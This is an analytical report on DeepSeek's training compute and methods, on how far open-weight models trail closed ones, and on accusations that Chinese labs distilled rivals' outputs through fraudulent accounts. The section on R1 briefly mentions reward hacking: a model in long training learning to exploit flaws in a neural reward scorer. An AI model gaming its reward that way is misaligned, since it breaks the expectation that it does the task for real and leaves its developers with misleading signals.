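The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the 2.788 million chip-hours into 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer documents and 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which calculate as fast as H100s but have slower connections to one another. Pretraining took less than two months.

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours look credible. Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which works out to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip over the pretraining hours. That is about a third of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, which is normal for a large run. Anyone can verify the model's size, but this check also relies on DeepSeek's token count, which, as Amodei points out, outsiders cannot verify.

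The total leaves out earlier research, as DeepSeek acknowledged, and one experiment gives an idea of how much compute that research took. Before training V3 with 8-bit numbers, DeepSeek compared them with 16-bit numbers on two smaller models, using about a trillion tokens for each training run. The larger model resembled DeepSeek's previous model, V2, which uses 21 billion parameters per token. Training it both ways would have taken about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8 percent of the compute for V3's pretraining.

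The post-training figure is low partly because V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early model in the R1 series. The total excludes the cost of training that model, as well as salaries.

### The 50,000 chips

DeepSeek had far more chips than it used for V3, though nobody outside the company knows how many. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that it had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. Amodei guessed that this number was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had, and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from theirs.

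DeepSeek had less computing power than the count of 50,000 chips suggests. Patel and colleagues counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest seem to be H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, and some of those were still on order. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's peak speed, so all 50,000 chips together could do the training work of roughly 25,000 H100s. DeepSeek also shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used some for trading.

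The estimate is somewhat uncertain. It comes from a single firm, which presented it as a belief. Amodei warned that it might not be true and corrected his own earlier statement that all 50,000 were H100s. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's spending on servers at $1.6 billion, while OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, a summary of their article, gives $1.3 billion.

Even without the rest of the 50,000 GPUs, the 20,000 H800s and H100s could have repeated V3's final run about 60 times in a year. DeepSeek had only about 150 employees, but if it had even a fraction of that capacity for research, it was not a small lab in terms of compute.

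### How V3 saved compute and memory

A transformer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has read, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. In a long conversation these lists fill much of the chip's memory. DeepSeek's latent attention compresses them into one short list, c, by multiplying the token's internal representation h by a learned matrix W:

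c = W × h

The model stores c and a small extra key that encodes the token's position, and uses two more learned matrices to rebuild the keys and values from c. According to Patel and colleagues, this cuts the stored data by about 93 percent. The reduction mainly makes the model cheaper to run, but it also helps with reinforcement learning, in which the model must generate millions of long answers.

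V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with many small experts. It selects 8 of 256 for each token, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes. DeepSeek could have divided the same parameters among 64 experts, each four times as large, and used two per token for the same compute. But that would allow only about 2,000 combinations of experts, compared with about 400 trillion in V3's design, so small experts allow much finer specialisation. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as much compute to train on the same text, though it would probably also have learned more from it.

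A mixture-of-experts model tends to send too much of its input to a few experts, while the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the training error, but the penalty also interferes with learning. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that affects whether the model picks it but not how much weight its output gets. After every training step, the program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones.

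The experts are spread over many machines, and sending tokens between them would have taken about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek limited each token to four machines and scheduled most of the communication to happen while the chips were calculating.

In theory, chips can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but 8-bit numbers cover a much smaller range. If one value in a group is unusually large, the whole group has to be scaled down, and the small values lose precision. DeepSeek therefore scaled each group of 128 values separately. It also found that the H800 lost precision when adding many products, with an error of nearly 2 percent in the worst case of one test. DeepSeek fixed this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. In the trial runs, the model's error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit training.

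Of these methods, only the mixture of experts reduces the number of operations. The others, like FlashAttention, save memory or time instead.

The techniques also differed in how new they were. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the mixture of experts to a Google translation model of 2020 and the Mixtral language model of January 2024, and concludes that V3's design had precedents. DeepSeek itself had introduced latent attention in May 2024, and Patel and colleagues report that many leading American labs took notice. They also report that those labs had already been training with 8-bit numbers for some time, whereas DeepSeek described V3 as the first demonstration of such training on an extremely large model. If both accounts are right, the American labs had a useful unpublished method, and DeepSeek worked out its own version with some help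 from public research on smaller models.

### Was V3 on the usual cost curve?

Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which he treated as about a year older. His estimate of how much cheaper V3 should have been multiplies two factors:

expected saving = (yearly fall in cost)^(age gap in years) × quality gap

The first factor is his guess of 4x a year. The second is his estimate that V3 would have needed about twice the compute to match the American models. Multiplying the two gives 8x, so it would be normal for V3 to have cost an eighth as much as those models.

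Amodei disclosed only that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $20 million to $40 million, V3 was 3.6 to 7.2 times cheaper, which is why he called it "on-trend at best". The next table shows how the expected saving changes with his assumptions.

| Assumption | Yearly fall in cost | Age gap | Quality gap | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's calculation | 4x | 12 months | 2x | 8x |
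| The age gap he gives elsewhere in the essay | 4x | 7 to 10 months | 2x | 4.5x to 6.3x |
| Slower progress | 3x | 12 months | 2x | 6x |
| The rate his team published in 2020 | 1.68x | 12 months | 2x | 3.4x |
| V3 as good as the American models | 4x | 12 months | 1x | 4x |

The 8x is at the high end, but all of these results are close to the range for the actual saving. V3 was therefore roughly on trend, and his argument works well against the popular claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost others billions. It can't show whether DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of or behind the trend, because Anthropic has not published Sonnet's exact cost or what the figure includes.

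The assumption about the quality gap is the weakest. On MMLU-Pro, V3 scored 75.9 percent, against 78.0 for Sonnet and 72.6 for GPT-4o. The slope from the study of 809 models implies that V3 would have needed about 1.4 times as much compute to match Sonnet, and that its lead over GPT-4o was equivalent to about 1.7 times the compute. Sonnet was clearly better at fixing real software bugs (50.8 percent against 42.0), and V3 at competition mathematics (39.2 against 16.0).

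Those Sonnet scores are from the October 2024 version. *Anthropic CEO*, a critical reply on Hugging Face to the essay, argues that Amodei also had this version in mind when he called Sonnet better at coding, although the age gap he gives fits the original June version. Taking the age from one version and the quality from another overstates the expected saving.

The trend consists largely of better methods and engineering, so DeepSeek's place on it is not evidence that methods are unimportant. To stay on the trend, DeepSeek had to invent or copy about as much improvement as the American labs did. Amodei himself credited its team with "genuine and impressive innovations", mostly in engineering, and considered V3 more innovative than the more famous R1.

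### How R1 learned to reason

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason at length without being fine-tuned on worked examples. DeepSeek started from V3's pretrained base and trained it with the reinforcement learning method GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded answers for being correct and for keeping the reasoning separate from the final answer. The team didn't use a neural network to score the answers, because a model in long training tends to learn to exploit the flaws in such a network.

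Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, R1-Zero's success rate on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers became longer, and it increasingly checked and revised its work. It had learned some of this from V3's pretraining text, which contained many worked solutions, including some written by OpenAI's models.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. To make R1, the team first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned the base model on the combined set. A second round of reinforcement learning produced the final model.

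The table compares R1 with OpenAI's o1, using the scores that OpenAI reported.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and bug fixing but answered far fewer factual questions correctly. Reinforcement learning can train a model to use its knowledge, but most of its factual knowledge comes from pretraining.

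The first version of the R1 paper, in January 2025, gave no cost. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was hiding how many chips it had. The supplement to the peer-reviewed version, published in Nature in September, lists 147,000 H800 hours, worth $294,000 at $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 took 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, in Scientific American, points out that this excludes the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, V3. The total also omits preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which may have taken much more compute. Still, the final runs used only about 5 percent as many chip-hours as V3.

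### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released its first reasoning model, R1-Lite, on 20 November and R1 on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2026). It therefore took DeepSeek ten weeks to release a similar model and a little over four months to match o1 in mathematics.

OpenAI had disclosed the main idea behind o1, which was to use large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to reason before answering. Its announcement also included graphs of scores rising with more training and more time to think, and a few full examples of the model's reasoning. OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, the rewards, the training questions or the amount of compute. In June 2026 an OpenAI employee remarked that the company had disclosed too much. This is plausible, because rivals learned from the announcement that the approach worked and that scores kept rising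 with more compute, which could have saved them a long search. But anyone who used o1 could see that it reasoned at length, so saying less might have gained OpenAI only a few more months.

Most of the ingredients were already public. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR, a method that trains a model on its own written reasoning when that reasoning leads to a correct answer. DeepSeek published its GRPO training algorithm seven months before o1. In November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, a model trained partly with rewards for checkable answers. The exact algorithm may not have mattered much. In a small test, Guo and colleagues found that an older algorithm came close to GRPO after careful tuning, though it needed more compute and memory.

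DeepSeek thus already had a suitable procedure and a strong base model when o1 came out. R1 is good evidence that a prepared rival can quickly reproduce a method once it knows the method works. It is much weaker evidence of how long DeepSeek would have taken without o1.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek also found something OpenAI did not know. A reader commenting on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, asked whether R1-Zero's result was already obvious to the big labs or Amodei was deliberately playing it down. OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training to settle this.

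Amodei and Patel and colleagues agree that DeepSeek developed R1 so quickly because training reasoning models with reinforcement learning was new, so a small budget still brought large gains. Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough to make a huge difference. Google had released a reasoning model a month before R1. Both sources expected rivals to have more trouble catching up once the leaders spent much more on reinforcement learning.

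Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total and speculatively guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If that is right, R1 needed a tenth of o1's compute. Some of this tenfold gap would be ordinary progress, since o1's presumed base model, GPT-4o, came out seven months before V3. If methods improve threefold a year, seven months of progress would account for about 2x. The remaining 5x would come from some combination of DeepSeek's own efficiency, R1's weaker knowledge and errors in the o1 guess, which could itself be off by 5x.

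### DeepSeek's models in 2026

In April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes, Pro and Flash. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pro took only three times as much pretraining compute as V3 had 16 months earlier. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it rose more than eightfold over those 16 months.

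Despite this, DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning trailed the best closed models by only three to six months, about the same as the gap between o1 and R1. Catching up had not become clearly harder, at least in reasoning. But DeepSeek has been accused of training on the outputs of closed models, which would have given it some of the benefit of their compute, so the small gap is harder to interpret.

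V4 combines several published methods. Its optimiser is Muon, which Moonshot had already adapted to large models. DeepSeek also adopted a published design that widens the channel carrying information between layers. This design had often made training unstable in DeepSeek's tests, so DeepSeek required certain matrices to have no negative entries and each of their rows and columns to sum to one. This prevents signals from continually growing as they pass through the layers.

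DeepSeek also extended its earlier work on attention. V4 merges the stored data of several neighbouring tokens into one entry, and in some layers it looks up only the most relevant entries. With a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as many operations per token as the previous model, V3.2, and 10 percent as much stored data. For post-training, DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. A single model then wrote its own answers and learned to match the specialists' predictions for each token.

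Flash used about three-quarters of V3's pretraining compute, yet in DeepSeek's own tests its base model beat V3.2's, which is the same size as V3's, on most benchmarks. As a rough estimate, the new methods and data therefore made training at least 1.3 times as compute-efficient, and probably a good deal more, since Flash outperformed the older model rather than just matching it.

This efficiency did not keep DeepSeek ahead of other open-weight developers. When the final version of V4-Pro came out in August, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) described the company as trying to regain ground on Chinese rivals while it raised money and added computing capacity. V4.1-Flash followed in September with 552 billion parameters, almost twice as many as V4-Flash. Its published benchmark scores were higher than those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but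 OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra by then. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, found that early outside evidence suggested good performance for the price rather than a clear lead in ability.

DeepSeek's record strongly supports the view that methods matter. R1 scored 84.0 percent on MMLU-Pro, close to the 84.6 percent that Mertens and colleagues list for GPT-4.5. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, R1 used 30 to 140 times less training compute. However, R1 used more compute for each answer, and the two scores come from different testers. DeepSeek's record gives much weaker support to the view that methods stay secret for long, because DeepSeek worked out 8-bit training for itself and reproduced o1's kind of reasoning within months.

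DeepSeek has had less success matching the closed labs' breadth. V4-Pro still trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in factual knowledge. Private data or methods could explain the gap, but a comparison of DeepSeek's own models suggests that scale is a large part of the reason. The smaller Flash model shares nearly all its methods with Pro. With more reasoning time, Flash does about as well as Pro on reasoning tasks, but it has less factual knowledge and does worse on the hardest multi-step tasks.

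## How quickly open models catch up and what the lag can show

DeepSeek took a little over four months to match o1 in mathematics, and other open-weight developers have since caught up with other closed models after similar delays. The delay alone can't show whether the closed labs have valuable secrets, because different causes could produce the same delay.

### Measuring a lag

An open-weight model's lag is measured from the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models released at different times. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, on 1 September, according to Raschka. By 3 December, the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points.

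When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. Over the next 29 days it grew to 93 days because no better open-weight model appeared. Raschka also gives the lag for several well-known models on the day their weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026) | 95 days |
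| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, November 2026) | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon, December 2026) | 175 days |

These five numbers have no clear trend, and past trends in the lag have predicted it poorly. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line in June 2026 to the shrinking lag on one index. The line reached zero on 3 December, the date of Raschka's 93-day figure. Dborin didn't take the forecast seriously, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Coding was the exception, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two.

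Mozilla used data from the nonprofit evaluator METR to compare the length of task that open and closed models complete half the time, and found open models 4.4 months behind. That length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but no such extrapolation has come true so far.

### Why the estimates differ

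Using an index that combines many benchmarks, researchers at Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. They averaged over every day of the period, which gives a longer lag than counting only release days because the lag grows between releases. If a new open-weight leader appears every 100 days and is 80 days behind at release, the daily average is about 130 days. Daily averages and release-day figures are therefore closer than they look.

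But their definition of catching up was generous. They resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. Requiring a higher score outright would have raised the lag to six months. Over the same period, open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

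A larger problem is that many tests are saturated, meaning the best models already get nearly everything right. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several kinds of test.

| Test | V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS mock AIME) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
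| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

The first two tests left almost no room for GPT-5.5 to score higher. CAISI estimated that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier overall, while the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it did not pick out the ones where DeepSeek did badly.

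Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or by training it on similar tasks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high because evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions private, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI has also had access to some of the questions in one private test.

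CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running the models on its own servers. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 slightly outscored Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on competition mathematics, but scored 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8. Six to eight months is probably the best estimate of the general lag in mid-2026.

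In cybersecurity, the lag depends on the length of the task. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short exercises and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026.

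Kimi K3 shows how uneven a model's abilities can be. In July it led a ranking for front-end coding, the building of the parts of websites that users see. But in their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and CAISI found that it reached only step 17 of 32, on average, in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. In 41 exercises on exploiting browser flaws, K3 never ran its own code on the target, whereas the strongest models did so in about 20.

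All of these lags start from the closed model's release, although the lab may have had the model for months by then. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) notes that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. The article allows for a delay of 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos model and the release of Fable 5 in June 2026. Ergo matched Fable 5 after 175 days, or 289 days counting from the end of training. Open-weight developers have such delays too, but probably shorter ones.

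Cloutier and colleagues object to measuring one continuous lag because each benchmark belongs to an era. Researchers design a test to distinguish the models of their day, developers improve their models until the test is saturated, and then the field moves on to new tests. The article divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, a closed lab jumps ahead, and then others work out what it did. The time open models took to catch up with the first closed model of an era roughly halved from one era to the next. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

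The time followers take to catch up appears to have fallen quickly, but the leaders also released models more often. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. If catching up took 20 months in the first era, 10 in the second and 5 in the third, it took about 2.9, 2.5 and 3.0 closed releases respectively. Followers may not have gained at all when the lag is counted in releases.

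### What a steady lag proves

A follower can be behind in compute, in methods or in both. Take the growth rates used earlier, with training compute growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, and assume that the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's. If the leader has R times as much compute and the follower's methods are d months old, the lag in months is

12 × log(R × 3^(d/12)) / log(15)

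With current methods and a tenth of the compute, a follower would be 10.2 months behind. With equal compute and methods a year old, it would be 4.9 months behind. A lag of 4.1 months could mean that the follower has two-fifths of the leader's compute and the same methods, or that it has the same compute and methods that are ten months old. No measurement of the lag, however precise, can tell these apart. It takes evidence about how the lag changes, and each explanation of the labs' lead predicts something different:

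- **Secret methods only.** Followers stay behind until a method leaks, and then catch up suddenly, even if they have few chips.
- **Compute only.** The lag follows the compute gap. It should be about ten months for a tenfold gap, and release dates should not affect it.
- **Copying.** The lag depends on when the leaders release their models. Followers draw level some time after each release, fall behind at the next one and never lead. A lab that delays a release also delays its followers.

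In one case, a method seems to have spread quickly. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025, when the method behind o1 was new, and it grew afterwards. But the lag never reached zero. It has stayed within a few months for years, and no known leak explains this. This is strong evidence against one big, lasting secret but no evidence against a steady supply of smaller ones, because a lab that keeps finding methods that each take ten months to spread would also have a steady lead.

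Whether compute alone could explain the lag depends on which tests one trusts. The lag of eight to ten months on private tests is close to the ten months that a tenfold gap in compute predicts. CAISI's six to eight months correspond to a gap in effective compute of about 4x to 6x, and Epoch AI's four months to only 2.5x. If the followers have a tenth of the compute, these shorter lags mean that they have made up much of the difference in some other way. Compute also does not explain Ergo's lag well, because Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centres and its model still had a much longer lag than Moonshot's. However, Amazon may have used only a small part of its capacity for Ergo.

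Copying explains why open models repeatedly fall behind and catch up, and why they have not taken the overall lead. It doesn't explain K3.1 Pro well. Moonshot released its weights only 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out, which is hardly long enough to study Fable 5.1, work out its methods and train a rival from scratch. Moonshot reused K3's base, so it could have borrowed something from Fable 5.1 during post-training, but it more likely worked from older models and its own ideas. K3.1 Pro also came first in front-end coding, which a lab that only copied would not have achieved.

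None of the three explanations is enough alone, and a large compute gap, partly offset by copying and by the followers' own work, fits the record best.

### Can a lab compete with a tenth of the compute?

Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that a lab spending a tenth as much on compute as its rivals can narrow the gap in capabilities but probably can't close it. Anthropic had a tenfold lead over MiniMax and Zhipu AI in compute spending in 2025, and OpenAI's lead was larger. Ho considers three ways to compensate: inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods and training on the outputs of their models. Each helps only if it benefits the poorer lab more than the richer one.

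Ho doubts that poorer labs invent faster, and Moonshot's record is consistent with this. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* reports the company's estimate that new architecture, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. Moonshot released the two models a year apart, so by its own account its efficiency grew slightly less than the threefold a year estimated for the field. That rate is impressive for a company of its size, but it would not reduce a leader's advantage.

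Replication helps, but Ho doesn't believe it yields a tenfold gain. As a rough guide, he cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3 percent when other firms in similar technologies raised their research spending by 10 percent. As he concedes, market value is very different from training efficiency, so the comparison adds little. The large sums that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend on their own experiments are better evidence for his view.

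Ho expects the largest savings to come from training on the leaders' outputs. He guesses, with low confidence, that this could produce several-fold savings but not tenfold. He admits that his evidence is limited and that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could prove him wrong.

Epoch AI's data on individual models suggest that followers have already caught up more than this argument implies, at least on public benchmarks. The table pairs closed models with open-weight models that later scored about the same on Epoch's index.

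| Closed model | Open-weight model | Delay | Closed model's training compute relative to the open one's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0 points) | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (142.2) | 93 days | 8x |
| GPT-5 (150.0) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 173 days | 11x |

If methods improve threefold a year, the passage of time explains a saving of 1.3x in the first case and 1.7x in the second. That leaves a factor of six or seven unexplained in both. Some of it could be error, since Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. K2.5 also didn't quite reach GPT-5's score, and tuning to benchmarks could account for more. But if even half of the remainder, on a logarithmic scale, is real, the followers gained about 2.5x from better methods, borrowed outputs or both.

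Ho thinks the lag has been fairly steady because the overall compute gap has also been steady, though he calls this a weak guess. He expected little narrowing over the next two or three years, since American companies were building data centres with millions of chips while export controls limited what Chinese companies could buy. He quotes Zhipu AI's Tang Jie, who said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Tang had no obvious reason to exaggerate the American lead, but Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 then did better on CAISI's tests, relative to the frontier, than V4-Pro had two months earlier.

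The case that the gap had closed looked strongest in July 2026, when K3 was released. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the strongest American models in front-end coding. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up in frontier AI. Both claims relied mainly on public rankings. Mowshowitz notes that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the Chinese trend line, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. K3 also seemed clearly weaker than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, so the gap was at least three months.

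A more careful case against Ho comes from Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*, a July 2026 discussion. Lambert had expected rising training costs to widen the gap and was surprised to see the reverse. The two suggest several reasons:

- Chinese labs may get more from each dollar, perhaps because talent and computing cost less there. An engineer at Moonshot told Lambert that it also helps to be catching up rather than pushing the frontier.
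- They have more chips than official sales suggest, because they rent them abroad or smuggle them in. Domestic chips are also becoming usable, and Meituan says it trained its latest LongCat model entirely on Chinese ones.
- They have few customers to serve. OpenAI has to run its models for around a billion people, while a Chinese lab can use a larger share of its chips for research.
- They have begun to buy training data and practice tasks from outside suppliers, possibly at a discount once the leading labs have finished with them.

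These are informed guesses, since none of the companies publishes the figures. If they are right, Ho's tenfold figure overstates the gap in the compute that matters for making models. But cheap computing, foreign chips and idle capacity all help the followers because compute is valuable. Most of the objections to Ho are therefore about how much compute the followers have, and they don't challenge his view of how important compute is.

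The gap between open and closed models also depends on which labs choose to release their weights. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing many others, so the best open Chinese model may not be the best Chinese model. If Moonshot did the same, the open-weight lag would suddenly grow even though Chinese labs were just as capable as before.

### How methods spread

Published papers are the most visible way methods spread between labs. They don't particularly favour labs that are behind, because closed labs read them too and can adopt whatever DeepSeek or Moonshot describes.

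When a model is released openly, other developers can run it, inspect its design and build on it. Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), says that some Chinese companies began developing large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many came close to the best open models in just six months. This is good evidence that published recipes and weights let a capable team skip years of work. It is weaker evidence about closed labs' secrets, because the models these companies nearly matched were open and their methods were largely public.

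Researchers who change employers take some of their know-how with them, and others talk to friends at rival labs. Ho gives the example of staff who left OpenAI for the French developer Mistral AI. People also move the other way, especially from universities to rich companies, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. On balance, the spread of know-how through people may well favour the leaders.

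Sometimes knowing that a result is possible is enough for other labs to reproduce it. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first. This knowledge favours followers, because the leader learns nothing when someone repeats its result. Ho has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced o1's method about two weeks after OpenAI announced the model.

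## Training on a rival's outputs as an explanation of catch-up

Anyone with access to a closed model can save its answers and train another model on them. A follower that did this on a large scale could catch up without learning the leader's methods or matching its compute. The speed of its catch-up would therefore be poor evidence of how much methods or compute matter. American labs accuse most of the well-known Chinese developers of training on their models' outputs. Epoch AI considers this the most convincing explanation of how a lab with few chips could keep up.

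### What a model can learn from another's text

Distillation originally meant training one model, the student, to match the probabilities that a stronger model, the teacher, assigns to every possible next token. Nvidia made Minitron this way. At each position in the text, training reduces

loss = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the teacher gives "so" 70 percent, "therefore" 20 percent and "thus" 10 percent, the student learns from all three numbers at once.

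Commercial services return text. Some also give the probability of the token the model chose, but none of the big providers gives the probabilities of all the possible tokens, according to the software company MindStudio. The follower can therefore only fine-tune its model on the finished answers, with a loss of −log q(x) for each chosen token x, where q(x) is the probability the follower's model gives that token. Most people now call this distillation too.

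If the service picks each token with the probability the teacher gives it, training on the text approximates matching the teacher's probabilities, because the average of −log q(x) over many samples approaches the first formula. Sampled text is a noisier signal, so the student needs more of it. Text also works when the two models split words into different tokens, which makes matching probabilities awkward.

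Training on a rival's outputs saves compute because the follower's model doesn't have to find the solutions itself. Suppose a model can solve a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts. In reinforcement learning, it would have to write about a thousand answers to produce one worth rewarding, whereas a stronger model's transcript already contains a complete solution. Training on the transcripts takes little compute. For a model with DeepSeek V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters, 100 billion tokens of transcripts would take about 2.9 × 10²² FLOP, which is 0.3 percent of V4-Pro's pretraining compute and would cost roughly $65,000 at the rental prices used earlier. The follower still has to do the pretraining, so copying only partly makes up for a lack of chips.

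### The accusations

Shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained the model partly on ChatGPT's outputs, according to the think tank FDD (2026). In a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work and of using new methods to get around OpenAI's defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

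Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. In September, a second report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), covered seven Chinese companies.

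| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu AI | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
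| SenseTime | – | no total |

Not all of these exchanges became training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers, keeping at least some of them for training. It also says Alibaba used Claude to help build its training software. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this route harder to stop than direct collection.

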